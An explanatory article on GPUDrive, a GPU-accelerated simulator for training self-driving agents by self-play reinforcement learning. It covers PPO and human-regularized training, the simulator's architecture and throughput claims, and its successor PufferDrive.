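# Eugene Vinitsky and GPUDrive, a GPU-accelerated multi-agent driving simulator

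## Why did Vinitsky's group want a faster driving simulator?

GPUDrive is an open-source simulator of road traffic for training neural networks to drive. Eugene Vinitsky's group at New York University, the Emerge Lab, built it with Brennan Shacklett of Stanford University on top of Madrona, a game engine that runs many small simulations at once on one graphics card (GPU). *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) describes the simulator and the first agents trained in it. The paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025. The simulator represents road users as boxes and roads as lines, because it is for studying how vehicles should move among each other, not how to recognise them in camera images. Its main attraction is its speed, which its developers report as over a million simulated steps per second.

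### Learning to drive by self-play

The agents in GPUDrive are road users controlled by a neural network, and they learn by reinforcement learning. At each step, an agent receives an observation of its surroundings and picks an action, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. Sometimes it also gets a reward, a number that scores how well it did, and training changes the network to increase the total reward over the whole drive. By default, GPUDrive gives a reward of 1 for reaching the assigned end point and 0 otherwise.

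Suppose two cars approach a crossing without traffic lights. At the start of training, their choices are close to random, so most attempts end in a crash or off the road and earn no reward. Occasionally one car brakes by chance, the other passes, and both arrive. Training then makes braking slightly more likely in similar situations, and after very many attempts, one car regularly brakes to let the other pass.

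The algorithm that makes these adjustments is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). It lets the current network drive for a while and estimates for each action the advantage $A_t$, which is how much better the drive went than a learned forecast had predicted. Then it changes the network to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\right)\right]$$

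where $\rho_t$ is the probability of the action under the new network divided by its probability under the old one. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a common setting, there is nothing to gain from making a good action more than 20% likelier in one round. If the car braked with probability 10% and that turned out well, the round has no reason to push the figure past 12%. Small steps keep the learning stable. They also make PPO hungry for data, since after each round the changed network has to generate new drives.

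In self-play, a copy of the learner drives the other car. Vinitsky defines self-play as "anything where an agent plays a copy of itself" in *Interviewing Eugene Vinitsky on self-play for self-driving*, a 2025 Interconnects podcast. Each car at the crossing acts on its own observations, but both run the same network, so the traffic gets more competent as the learner does.

The crossings come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of over 100,000 real traffic scenarios that the self-driving company Waymo recorded with sensor-equipped cars in several US cities. Each scenario lasts nine seconds, at ten frames a second, and includes a map and the tracks of the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians that the recording car could detect. GPUDrive starts each road user at its first recorded position and uses its last recorded position as the goal, but doesn't require it to get there the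 same way as in the recording.

### Why self-play had worked in games and not on roads

Self-play produced superhuman play in Go and human-level play in the video games StarCraft and Dota, but it has had little effect on robots that share space with people. Although companies keep their driving software secret, Kazemkhani and colleagues think most of it combines predictions learned from recorded human motion with hand-tuned cost functions. They credit this approach with much of the progress on real roads, but they consider it weak at long-term behaviour, planning for contingencies, and dealing with people in rare, complicated situations.

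Vinitsky's group attributed the absence of self-play partly to a shortage of simulated experience. Multi-agent learning needs billions of steps, and existing driving simulators could not produce them at a reasonable rate.

The other difficulty is that driving has no single best strategy. A two-player game like Go has, in principle, an unbeatable strategy that self-play can converge on. Drivers mostly have compatible goals, and many conventions would work equally well as long as everyone followed the same one. Agents trained only against copies of themselves have no reason to prefer the right side of the road to the left. They may also drive much closer together than people would tolerate, since each can rely on the others to react exactly as it would. On Interconnects, Vinitsky gave the example of agents flashing their blinkers left-left-right-right to announce a turn and its speed. This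 code would work perfectly among the copies, but human drivers wouldn't understand it.

A faster simulator directly helps only with the volume of experience, and does not by itself make simulated drivers keep to the right. But the group's earlier projects suggest that the two problems are not so easy to separate.

### What a training run cost before GPUDrive

*Nocturne* (Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2022) presented a two-dimensional simulator that already used Waymo's recordings. To save time, it calculated geometrically which objects a driver could see instead of drawing camera images. An object was visible if it lay within a cone 120 degrees wide and 80 metres deep and no other vehicle blocked it. This let the simulator run at more than 2,000 steps per second on ordinary processors.

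In a short history of the lab's simulators in *PufferDrive 2.0*, Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report that agents in Nocturne reached 80% of their goals after about two days of training on one GPU. The original figures differ slightly. Vinitsky and colleagues reported 3 billion steps in those two days, or about 17,000 per second, using ten processor cores alongside the GPU. On scenes from outside the training set, their agents reached 71.7% of goals, and 20.3% of vehicles collided with something. The experiments covered five conditions with five repetitions each, for a total of 1,200 GPU-hours.

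The agents failed mostly where they had to wait for another car or merge with it. Vinitsky and colleagues also mixed cars from separate training runs in the same scene to find out whether each run had invented its own conventions, and saw no sign of it. They suspected that the agents were not good enough yet, and that clashing conventions might appear only once the cars could handle interactions. If that is right, researchers need enough simulated experience to train competent drivers before they can properly study human-compatible driving.

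Two years later, the trained drivers were more competent but clashed with human driving. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained PPO agents in Nocturne that reached 93% of their goals and collided 4% of the time when every car ran the same network. The collision rate rose to 24% in human replay, a test in which the network drives one car and all the others repeat recorded human movements. Some of those collisions happened because replayed cars never brake for anyone, but that can't explain all of them, since a different training method removed more than half.

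Their method, human-regularized PPO, starts with a second network that imitates human drivers. It needs only 30 minutes of recorded driving. During self-play, the agent then pays a small penalty for departing from what the imitating network $\tau$ would do. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $\tau$ and the agent's own network $\pi$, over the 651 available combinations of steering and acceleration:

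$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_{a} \tau(a \mid o)\,\log\frac{\tau(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}$$

The penalty grows when the agent gives a low probability to an action a human would often take. In the best version, the penalty had a weight of 0.06 and the ordinary PPO objective had a weight of 0.94. The collision rate in human replay fell to 10%, and agents driving with others of the same type still reached 93% of their goals.

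These experiments took a long time. One run of 140 million steps on 200 scenarios took about five days on a GPU, and the agents were still improving when it ended. Cornelisse and Vinitsky tried nine values for the weight of the penalty, which would take one GPU a month and a half at five days each. To save computing, they cut the training set to 50 scenarios when they checked results across ten random seeds. On 10,000 unfamiliar scenarios, the human-regularized agents reached 87% of their goals, and the researchers expected that training on more scenarios would close this gap.

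Vinitsky and Cornelisse (2024) wrote in *Building Digital Twins via GPU-Accelerated Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, a report to the US Department of Transportation, that they "were bottlenecked by simulator speed". GPUDrive was their response. But simulator speed may not have been the only bottleneck. The study's 140 million steps in five days work out to only about 320 per second, far below what Nocturne could simulate. If those were agent steps (one road user advanced by a tenth of a second), most of the five days must have gone into something other than simulation, such as running and updating the network. In that case, a faster simulator would not have been enough without faster training code.

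### Gigaflow and the case for scale

The best evidence that far more experience would help comes from Gigaflow, a simulator that Vinitsky worked on at Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train a single network with PPO, without human data, on roughly a trillion steps, or 1.6 billion km of driving. This is about 7,000 times the experience of the human-regularized agents. At 2,000 steps per second, simulating that many steps would have taken nearly sixteen years.

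Gigaflow's agents drive to random goals on eight maps, with up to 150 road users in each running copy. The reward has terms for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, and obeying red lights and stop signs. Training varies the weights of these terms from agent to agent, so some cars drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a rare few are willing to drive against the traffic. No car can observe another's weights or goal, so each has to be ready for all kinds of drivers, and a private code of blinker signals would be of little use. Vinitsky says this uncertainty, together with the need to avoid collisions, pushes the agents towards generally sensible driving. Not all conventions emerge this way, however. He told Interconnects that stop signs, for example, are a human concept, so somebody has to write that law into the reward.

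One of the tests shows the effect of scale. Stationary obstacles force several highway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million steps of training, the cars leave their lanes and crash. After a billion, they drive forward and avoid collisions, but only those on the right get through. At 10 billion, a car from the far left lane sometimes gets through, and at 100 billion all of them do so reliably. The human-regularized study stopped at 140 million steps. Its scenes were short and its task easier, so the step counts are not exactly comparable, but these results suggest that a few hundred million steps are not enough for difficult traffic.

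The finished network beat the best earlier results on three independent driving benchmarks, each previously led by a different specialised system. In long simulated drives, it averaged 17.5 years, or over 3 million km, between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers, but this comparison favours the network because every other car in those drives was a copy of it with its settings adjusted towards safety. The benchmark results are better evidence of robustness because other software controls the traffic.

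Gigaflow took about eight researchers and engineers a year and a half. Its paper came out in February 2025, so the project probably overlapped with GPUDrive. A full run takes under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs and, at the paper's rate of less than $5 per million km, costs under $8,000. An academic group could conceivably afford that, but would find it harder to get eight people to write the simulator and the training code.

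Vinitsky drew general lessons from the project in the interview with Interconnects. He said the "total amount of experience generated" has to grow. He is less sure that the network should, because a larger one takes longer to make each decision and so yields fewer samples. He also considers PPO a good algorithm for many agents at once, because it had done well in cooperative games and two-player contests, and now seemed to do well in driving, where interests partly conflict.

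Vinitsky thinks the self-driving industry may have turned away from reinforcement learning too early. Companies were unusually open to it around 2021, when he was interviewing with them. By his account, almost all of them have since switched to imitating human drivers, and many have wound down their reinforcement learning teams, which he says "may be wrong". Part of his argument is that a simulator learned from recorded data, a popular alternative, has to include a model of the other drivers. If that model already drove as well as a human, there would be little left for reinforcement learning to do, and if it doesn't, the agent practises among poor drivers. Self-play avoids this problem by letting the other drivers improve too.

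Vinitsky co-authored Gigaflow, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but he raised the main cautions himself. All the results are from simulation, where there are limited ways to measure human-level driving. The network is given the positions of nearby cars, so perception remains unsolved. He guessed that the network would do "pretty okay" among human drivers on a real road, but said the safety driver should stay in the car.

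Vinitsky advises graduate students to demonstrate an idea in its smallest form, with as few barriers as possible. He was talking about language models, which students often add to projects that don't need them and which make training very slow. A slow simulator is the same kind of barrier, because someone who waits five days for each result will not test many ideas, however small. Kazemkhani and colleagues describe the purpose of GPUDrive as shortening experiments and letting academic labs reach scale on a limited computing budget.

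## How does GPUDrive simulate traffic?

GPUDrive runs hundreds of traffic scenarios in parallel on one GPU, each in its own world, and advances all of them by 0.1 seconds at a time. In each step, the simulator computes each agent's observations and passes them to the neural network, which returns an action for each agent. The simulator then moves the agents, checks for collisions, assigns rewards and removes the agents that have arrived. A scenario ends after 91 steps.

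### From recording to world

A script first has to convert Waymo's recordings into files that the simulator can load. According to GPUDrive's installation guide, a 16-core processor converts about 250 scenarios a minute, so 100,000 would take almost seven hours. The lab also offers converted files for download. Users choose how many worlds to run and which scenarios to load into them. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), for example, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues trained agents on 800 scenarios at a time and drew a new set every 2 million steps.

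Vinitsky and Cornelisse report that most scenarios have eight to ten moving road users and an average of 50 parked cars. The network controls only the road users that have to move, and the parked cars remain as obstacles. GPUDrive leaves out any road user that the recording car first detected after the opening frame, because it would have to appear suddenly, possibly on top of an agent that had left its recorded path. The simulated roads are therefore somewhat emptier than the real ones.

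About 2% of goals are unreachable because of errors in Waymo's maps, which sometimes label the exit of a parking lot as an impassable road edge. GPUDrive makes road users with unreachable goals repeat their recorded movements and doesn't count them as agents.

### What an agent can see

An observation is a list of numbers. GPUDrive's *GPU Drive Multi-Agent Environments Documentation* specifies six for the agent: its speed, length and width, the two coordinates of its goal, and whether it has collided. Each other road user adds ten numbers for its speed, position, orientation, size and type. Each piece of road adds thirteen, including its position and its type, such as lane, road edge or stop sign. All positions are relative to the agent, so a left turn gives the network much the same input wherever in the city it happens.

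The simplest observation type covers everything within a fixed radius, such as 100 metres, even a car hidden behind a truck. Kazemkhani and colleagues call this somewhat unphysical and intended it mainly for debugging and quick tests. Cornelisse and colleagues nevertheless used a radius for their main training runs. They reduced it to 50 metres and gave the agents no memory of earlier steps, to make the limits on perception semi-realistic. Their agents also can't tell a parked car from one about to pull out.

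The other two types imitate LIDAR, the laser scanner on many self-driving cars. One sends out 3,000 rays in all directions, and each ray stops at the first object it hits, so vehicles block the view of whatever is behind them. The other imitates a human's view by concentrating the rays in a cone, for example 120 degrees wide, and letting the agent turn its head as one of its actions. Both hide too much because every object is a box of the same fixed height, so the rays can't pass over the hood of a car as a real sensor's view often can.

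GPUDrive stores a map only as a set of lines, so none of the observation types include which lanes connect to which. This format makes it easier to add other driving datasets, but it also makes it hard to use planning methods that need a proper road map or to define a reward for staying in the middle of a lane.

### How the vehicles move

For each agent, the network chooses one of 13 steering values and one of 7 accelerations, which makes 91 combinations.

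By default, GPUDrive then moves the vehicle with a bicycle model, which treats the two front wheels as one wheel and the two rear wheels as another. The heading $\theta$ changes at the rate

$$\dot\theta = \frac{\bar v\,\cos\beta\,\tan\delta}{L}, \qquad \beta = \arctan\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\tan\delta\right)$$

where $\bar v$ is the speed halfway through the step, $\delta$ the steering angle and $L$ the length of the vehicle. The angle $\beta$ is the difference between where the vehicle points and where its centre is going. At 10 metres per second, with the wheels turned by 10 degrees, a car 5 metres long turns by about 2 degrees in one step. A truck twice as long turns by only 1 degree.

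GPUDrive also offers a simplified model that Fu, Gulino and colleagues described in *Waymax* (2023), a paper on a simulator from Waymo's own researchers. Its steering formula is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + s_t\left(v_t\,\Delta t + \tfrac{1}{2}a_t\,\Delta t^2\right)$$

The bracketed term is the distance the vehicle travels during the step, given its speed $v_t$ and acceleration $a_t$. The steering command $s_t$ sets how much the vehicle turns per metre.

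The advantage of this model is that it also works backwards, from a vehicle's motion to the actions that produced it. To imitate human drivers, a network needs examples of what they did in each situation, but Waymo recorded only how the vehicles moved, not what their drivers did with the steering wheel and pedals. Suppose a car speeds up from 10 to 10.2 metres per second within one step. Its acceleration must have been 2 metres per second squared, and it covered 1.01 metres. If its heading changed by 0.0202 radians (just over one degree) over that distance, then $s_t$ was 0.02 per metre, a curve with a radius of 50 metres.

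If steering and acceleration can take any value, this calculation always gives an answer, but the answer may be implausible because small errors in the recorded positions can look like violent manoeuvres. Fu and colleagues count a movement as physically infeasible if it needs more than 6 metres per second squared of acceleration or a curve tighter than about 3.3 metres in radius. Because of these position errors, Vinitsky and Cornelisse imitated only the drives of the recording cars, whose positions were more accurate than those of the vehicles around them.

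The default model is not fully invertible, and vehicles that replay the actions recovered from a recording stray further from it than they do under the simplified model. But the simplified model ignores vehicle length, so a truck corners exactly like a small car.

### Collisions, goals and rewards

After moving the agents, GPUDrive checks whether any of them have hit each other. Cars and cyclists also count as having collided when they cross a road edge, but pedestrians do not. The check works only for convex shapes, which have no dents, such as boxes. A truck with its trailer at an angle could not be represented by a single convex shape.

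By default, an agent is rewarded only for coming within a set distance of its goal (2 metres in the study by Cornelisse and colleagues), which earns it 1. Its episode ends when it arrives or collides. Because the recording doesn't show where agents would go after reaching their goals, GPUDrive removes them on arrival, so they can't block other agents.

Under this default, an agent that crashes loses only the reward it might still have earned. An agent with little chance of arriving in time therefore has little to lose from a risky manoeuvre. Kazemkhani and colleagues also discount future rewards by 1% per step during training, which favours haste. At the start of a drive, arriving after five seconds is worth 0.61 and arriving after nine seconds is worth 0.40. The default reward doesn't cover traffic rules, so an agent can run a stop sign without losing anything. The simulator has optional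 collision penalties, which the group used in later work.

### Why a game engine suits a graphics card

A GPU can run tens of thousands of threads at once, but it is fast only if neighbouring threads do the same operation on data that are stored side by side in memory. Traffic doesn't fit this pattern, because one simulated world may contain three moving cars and the next forty, each doing something different.

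Madrona organizes the simulation using an entity-component-system, a design common in video games. An entity is a thing in the simulation, such as a car. Its components are its data, such as its position, speed and reward. A system is a rule that runs on every entity with certain components, so a movement rule would apply to everything with a position and a speed.

*An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation* (Shacklett, Rosenzweig et al., 2023) describes how Madrona adapts this design to GPUs. Madrona stores all entities of one kind, from every world, in a single table. Each entity has a row, each component has a column, and an extra column identifies the entity's world. To apply a rule, the GPU usually assigns one thread to each row. The threads run in groups of 32, and because the table is shared, all 32 read neighbouring entries. If each world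 had its own table with two cars in it, only two threads in a group would read from the same table.

To measure the benefit, Shacklett and colleagues also built a version that gives each world its own thread and its own tables. In a hide-and-seek game with physics and simulated LIDAR, that version was 42 times slower and used 1.9% of the GPU's computing power, compared with 33% for the shared tables. In the card game Hanabi, which has little parallel work within each world, it was only five times slower. Traffic is closer to hide-and-seek, since each scenario has many road users that need their own observations and collision checks. In both, when every agent observes every other agent, the work grows with the square of the number of agents. In hide-and-seek, the total number of agent updates per second began to fall once a world had more than ten agents.

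### C++ rules and Python experiments

GPUDrive's developers wrote the rules for observations, movement and rewards in C++. In Madrona, each rule is a function for a single entity, so the developers don't have to think about parallel threads. Madrona adds the code that applies the function to every matching entity, and compiles all the rules into one large GPU program.

The CPU starts this program once per step. If it started each rule separately, the delays would add up, because even the hide-and-seek game has around 200 tasks per step. The CPU would also have to interrupt the GPU to count the possible collisions before launching the check on them. The same C++ code can run without a GPU, an option Madrona's developers provide for debugging and visualisation.

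Researchers can run their experiments entirely in Python, through the interface of Gymnasium, a standard library for reinforcement learning. Madrona lets the learning code read and write the simulator's tables directly in GPU memory, without copying observations, actions and rewards back and forth. Changing a setting such as the number of worlds takes one line of Python. Adding a new rule takes more work because the researcher has to edit the C++ code, delete the stored GPU program and compile it again.

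Fu and colleagues avoided C++ by writing Waymax in JAX, a Python library that compiles array operations for GPUs. This also lets simulation and training run as a single program. Shacklett and colleagues argue that arrays are cumbersome, and often inefficient, for simulators that need complex data structures and many branching rules. GPUDrive's collision check relies on such a data structure.

### Large maps, many collisions and uneven scenarios

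Waymo's maps describe road edges and lane lines as chains of points 10 centimetres apart, so even a small map can have tens of thousands of points. These fill up memory and make the observations repetitive, so GPUDrive removes some of them with the Visvalingam–Whyatt algorithm, which calculates the area of the triangle formed by each point and its two neighbours. The point with the smallest triangle contributes least to the shape of the line, so the algorithm deletes it, recalculates the triangles next to it and repeats this until all remaining triangles are larger than a chosen threshold. Triangles along a straight line have an area of zero, so a straight road edge of 100 metres shrinks from about 1,000 points to two. Bends keep more of their points.

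This leaves 10 to 15 times fewer points but makes curves slightly coarser. Cornelisse and colleagues also limited each agent to seeing at most 200 road points, chosen at random if more were within its radius, and their agents still learned to stay on the road.

Collision checks take a lot of computation because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of road users. With 64 road users, there are 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs, and with 128 there are 8,128. Road edges add far more checks. If the map has 960 pieces of road edge, comparing each with all 64 road users takes another 61,440 checks per step in every world.

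GPUDrive skips most of these checks with a bounding volume hierarchy, a tree of nested boxes. Each object gets a box, and neighbouring boxes are grouped into larger ones, up to one around the whole scenario. To find what a car might be touching, the simulator starts at the top and ignores every branch whose box doesn't overlap the car. It then examines the exact shapes of the few pairs that are left. The 1,024 objects in this example fit into a tree with ten levels of branching. If only one of the two boxes overlaps the car at each level, the search takes 20 quick tests per road user, or 1,280 in total instead of more than 63,000 checks. In practice, the boxes partly overlap, so the search follows more branches, and the simulator must also update the tree as cars move.

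GPUDrive allocates memory only for the agents present in each world. If it reserved space in every world for as many agents as the fullest one contains, a quiet side street would use as much memory as a crowded junction. Kazemkhani and colleagues say a JAX simulator probably couldn't allocate memory this way.

GPUDrive's developers describe their remedies as partial, and the memory savings do not extend to the data passed to Python. There, each world has 128 agent slots by default, and a mask marks the ones the network controls. Every slot has space for ten numbers about each of the 127 others, which comes to more than 160,000 numbers per world even if only three cars are driving. In *PufferDrive 2.0*, Cornelisse and colleagues later identified memory layout and batching overhead as the obstacles to making GPUDrive faster.

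## How fast is GPUDrive, and what does "a million steps per second" count?

GPUDrive can advance more than a million road users by one time step every second, but most of them are parked cars. The simulator is also much faster on its own than during training. When Vinitsky's group trained agents in it for a full day in 2025, they collected roughly 23,000 steps of experience per second.

### Parked cars in the count

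Scenarios differ in how many road users they contain, so Kazemkhani and colleagues measure speed in agent steps per second (ASPS):

$$\mathrm{ASPS} = \frac{S \times \sum_{k=1}^{N} |A_k|}{\Delta T}$$

Here $N$ is the number of worlds, $|A_k|$ the number of road users in world $k$, $S$ the number of time steps, and $\Delta T$ the time those steps take in seconds. Suppose the simulator takes two seconds to advance 500 worlds, each with 60 road users, by 90 steps. Its speed is then 500 × 60 × 90 / 2 = 1.35 million agent steps per second. But if only ten road users in each world have a destination to reach, the network gets 225,000 steps of driving experience per second.

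GPUDrive's peak of 2.3 million steps per second counts every road user, including parked cars. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds, so the simulator produces 64 hours of simulated time per second of real time, summed over all road users. The peak is about 200,000 when counting only controllable agents, the ones that must move to reach their goals. Kazemkhani and colleagues measured this on randomly sampled scenarios, which averaged 10.8 controllable agents each.

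Parked cars seem to explain only part of the difference. If a typical scenario has about 60 road users, leaving out the parked ones should reduce the count by a factor of five or six, but the difference is a factor of eleven or twelve. The scenarios used to measure the higher peak may have been more crowded.

The "1 million FPS" (frames per second) in the paper's full title counts agent steps, not complete traffic scenes. At 10.8 controllable agents per scene, 200,000 agent steps advance about 18,500 scenes by one step each.

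The 200,000 figure is the better guide to how much experience the simulator can supply, because PPO learns only from the agents that the network controls. Counting parked cars is also defensible, since the simulator has to include them in observations and collision checks.

### Comparisons with Nocturne and Waymax

Kazemkhani and colleagues also tested Nocturne, the lab's previous simulator, on its own and in parallel on 16 processor cores. It reached at most 15,000 agent steps per second. They describe GPUDrive as two to three orders of magnitude faster, but its 2.3 million steps per second is about 150 times Nocturne's best result, near the low end of that range. They acknowledge that Nocturne could probably be made faster. The group had reached 17,000 steps per second in training in 2022, which also suggests that 15,000 is not Nocturne's limit.

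Waymax, which also runs on GPUs, ran out of memory when Kazemkhani and colleagues tried more than 16 worlds in parallel. They report that GPUDrive can run nearly thirty times as many. Running many worlds is an important advantage on a GPU, but this result is mainly about memory. According to a comparison in *TerraZero*, a paper by Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) on a newer driving simulator, Waymax's developers reported 319,000 agent steps per second on a server-grade GPU. GPUDrive's peak would be about seven times higher, if both figures count the same kinds of road users.

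GPUDrive's speed also depends on what the agents observe. Simulated LIDAR is about three times faster than the simple radius observation, even though it sends out 3,000 rays per agent. This is probably because the rays can use the same tree of nested boxes as the collision checks to skip most objects, while the radius observation has to go through long lists of road users and road points.

### Why training is slower than simulation

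Training throughput is the number of agent steps per second when simulation, the network's decisions and learning all run together. In their study of scaling self-play, Cornelisse and colleagues collected 524,288 agent steps in each round of PPO. They went through these steps twice in minibatches of 16,384 and updated the network after each minibatch, for 64 updates per round.

Their training curves show 2 billion steps in 24 hours on one A100, a server-grade GPU, which works out to the figure of 23,000 per second. (Their text gives 1 billion steps for what appears to be the same run, which would halve the rate.) At 23,000 steps per second, a round took about 23 seconds. If the simulator ran at its peak of 200,000 controllable agent steps per second, it took up less than three of those seconds. In that case, even an infinitely fast simulator would have cut less than three hours from the 24-hour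 run.

The simulator may not have run at its peak speed, however. In an early version of the GPUDrive paper, Kazemkhani and colleagues warned that data collection slows considerably when worlds are frequently reset to the start of their scenarios. If the simulator removes agents when they crash, most last fewer than ten steps at the beginning of training, so it has to reset the worlds constantly. Cornelisse and colleagues let their agents drive on after a crash, which should have avoided most of this slowdown.

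In the same early version, Kazemkhani and colleagues already identified training, rather than data collection, as the bottleneck. They attributed this to not having found the best settings for using the data.

### Conflicting figures in the GPUDrive paper

Kazemkhani and colleagues give two training speeds that are hard to reconcile. In their introduction, they say their tuned algorithms process 30 million steps per hour on a consumer GPU, or about 8,300 per second. In their performance section, they report 200,000 to 500,000 controlled agent steps per second with PPO, 24 to 60 times as many.

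The figure in the introduction probably describes the group's older training code and was never updated. The group first used the PPO implementation from Stable Baselines 3, a widely used reinforcement learning library, and later added one based on PufferLib, a library designed for speed. In the code's instructions, Kazemkhani and colleagues list 25,000 to 50,000 steps per second for Stable Baselines and 200,000 to 500,000 for PufferLib. The introduction's figure is low even for Stable Baselines, but the group ran some of its early experiments on an older GPU.

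The higher range is also hard to explain, because it starts at the simulator's peak for controllable agents, 200,000, and goes up from there. Training includes simulation, so it can't be faster than simulation alone. Perhaps the training scenarios were busier than average.

Another possibility is that the range includes the empty agent slots in the data that GPUDrive passes to the network. Cornelisse and colleagues used 64 slots per world, so with 10.8 controllable agents, only about one slot in six is in use. Dividing the range by six gives 33,000 to 83,000, which is close to what the lab measured later. In a draft of the *PufferDrive 2.0* post, Cornelisse and colleagues specified that their speed comparison excluded "padding agents", so the lab knew that the two counts differ. But this is a guess, and it conflicts with the paper's description of the steps as controlled.

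### What others measured later

The published version of *PufferDrive 2.0*, a December 2025 post by Cornelisse and colleagues, lists GPUDrive's training throughput as 50,000 steps per second on an RTX 4080, a consumer GPU. Elsewhere, the post gives a figure of about 30,000.

In July 2026, Wu and colleagues, most of whom work at the vehicle software company Applied Intuition, measured lower speeds for GPUDrive, with 11,000 agent steps per second on a consumer GPU and 22,000 on a server-grade one. They have an interest in the comparison because their own system, TerraZero, is a rival. They report 560,000 and 1.3 million agent steps per second for it. Their table also lists vehicles as GPUDrive's only type of agent and gives it one vehicle model, although its developers describe cyclists and pedestrians as well, and two vehicle models.

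Wu and colleagues' speed measurements are more convincing than their list of features. The 22,000 they measured on a server-grade GPU nearly matches the 23,000 from the lab's own run on an A100. They also measured PufferDrive, the lab's successor to GPUDrive, at 320,000 on a consumer GPU, the same figure its developers give. Only their figure of 11,000 differs much, at roughly a third to a fifth of the lab's numbers. Differences in GPU, training code and number of worlds could all contribute to that gap.

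### The rebuild as PufferDrive

Cornelisse and colleagues found that waiting a full day for results slowed everything from debugging to research. They rebuilt the simulator around PufferLib with Spencer Cheng of Puffer.ai to reduce the overheads from memory layout and batching (assembling the agents' data into blocks for the network).

The old layout could waste most of the space it reserved at the settings of the A100 run. With 800 worlds, 64 slots per world and about 3,000 numbers per observation, the simulator sets aside space for 154 million numbers at every step. If each world has an average of 10.8 agents, only 26 million of these numbers belong to learning agents. The training code then has to pick out the real agents' observations and pack them together.

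PufferDrive can add worlds until it reaches a set number of agents, instead of fixing the number of worlds. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) added random scenarios until it had 1,024 agents, on an RTX 4080 with 16 GB of memory. PufferDrive's observations are also smaller, at 1,848 numbers by default, according to Emerge Lab's *PufferDrive* documentation.

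The first version of PufferDrive trained at about 200,000 steps per second on one GPU, and version 2.0 reaches 320,000 on an RTX 4080. For a run of a billion steps, which is a realistic length for this kind of training, the various speeds mean very different waits:

| Measurement | Source | Agent steps per second | Time for a billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUDrive, simulation only, all road users | Kazemkhani and colleagues | 2.3 million | 7 minutes |
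| GPUDrive, simulation only, controllable agents | Kazemkhani and colleagues | 200,000 | 83 minutes |
| GPUDrive, training on an A100 | Cornelisse and colleagues | 23,000 | 12 hours |
| GPUDrive, consumer GPU, measured by a rival | Wu and colleagues | 11,000 | 25 hours |
| PufferDrive, training on an RTX 4080 | Cornelisse and colleagues | 320,000 | 52 minutes |

Agents in PufferDrive reach 80% of their goals after about 4 minutes of training, compared with 1.7 hours in GPUDrive. That is 25 times faster, although throughput rose only about sixfold from GPUDrive's 50,000 steps per second in the same comparison. The rest must come from learning more per step, since at the stated speeds agents needed about 306 million steps in GPUDrive and 77 million in PufferDrive. Cornelisse and colleagues say the times reflect the efficiency of the algorithm as well as the speed of the simulator.

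The steps are not quite equivalent, either. GPUDrive removes agents when they arrive, while PufferDrive by default returns them to their starting positions and removes all other road users so that the returning agents can't hit anyone. Each agent then drives its route again on an empty road until the episode ends. These extra steps provide more data, but none of it teaches the agent to deal with traffic. If the published throughput includes them, PufferDrive's advantage in useful experience is somewhat smaller than its advantage in steps per second.

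### Simulation moves back to the CPU

PufferDrive runs its traffic simulation on the CPU and uses the GPU for the neural network. The simulator is written in C, compiles with an ordinary C compiler, and is part of Ocean, PufferLib's collection of simulated environments. *PufferLib 2.0* (2025) reports that each of the twelve environments then in Ocean could run at over a million steps per second on a single processor core. A simulator can evidently be very fast without a GPU, though a traffic scenario with many road users may well need more computation per step than those environments.

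When the lab moved simulation back to the CPU, training became about six to eleven times faster, depending on which of the lab's two figures for GPUDrive is right. This suggests that GPUDrive probably spent more of its training time preparing data for the network, running the network and learning from the results than moving cars and detecting collisions. The shares are unclear because the rebuild changed the memory layout, the observations and the training code all at once. Moving the simulation also freed the GPU to spend all its time on the network.

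TerraZero also builds on PufferLib and divides the work in the same way. Its simulator writes observations directly into memory that the training code can read, and reserves space only for the agents present. It also stores each number in 16 bits, which halves the data sent to the GPU. These measures speed up data handling, not traffic simulation. Wu and colleagues measured TerraZero at nearly twice PufferDrive's speed on both types of GPU.

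Simulating on the CPU has limits too. TerraZero's throughput rises from 1.3 million steps per second on one server-grade GPU to only 2.8 million on eight, possibly because the server's CPUs can't simulate traffic fast enough to keep all eight busy. Cornelisse and colleagues report that the first version of PufferDrive scaled linearly across several GPUs, but it was also much slower on each. GPU simulation may still be better when each step requires a lot of computation, as with simulated LIDAR.

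## What did agents trained in GPUDrive learn to do?

Agents trained in GPUDrive learned to reach almost all their goals, even in scenarios they had never seen, and they rarely crashed as long as every car ran the same network. They also learned to drive aggressively. In 2026, Vinitsky's group found that half an hour of recorded human driving made such agents slower and safer around replayed human traffic, though so far only in simulation.

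### From ten scenarios to a thousand

Kazemkhani and colleagues first trained agents on ten scenarios. They counted these as solved once agents reached their goals 95% of the time without colliding or leaving the road. Solving them took less than 3 minutes in GPUDrive and about 10 hours in Nocturne, averaged over three runs with different random seeds. They matched conditions in the two simulators as closely as they could.

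The GPUDrive paper reports that training was 200 to 300 times faster than in Nocturne. GPUDrive's peak simulation speed is only about 150 times Nocturne's, even counting parked cars, so Nocturne probably ran well below its peak during training. The agents were trained and tested in the same ten scenarios, so the experiment shows how quickly researchers can get a result, but not how well the agents would drive elsewhere.

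Agents needed less training time per scenario when they trained on more scenarios. With 32 scenarios, training took 2 minutes per scenario, or about an hour in total. With 1,024, it took about 15 seconds per scenario, presumably because skills carry over: a car that has learned to follow a bend on one map doesn't have to learn it again on the next.

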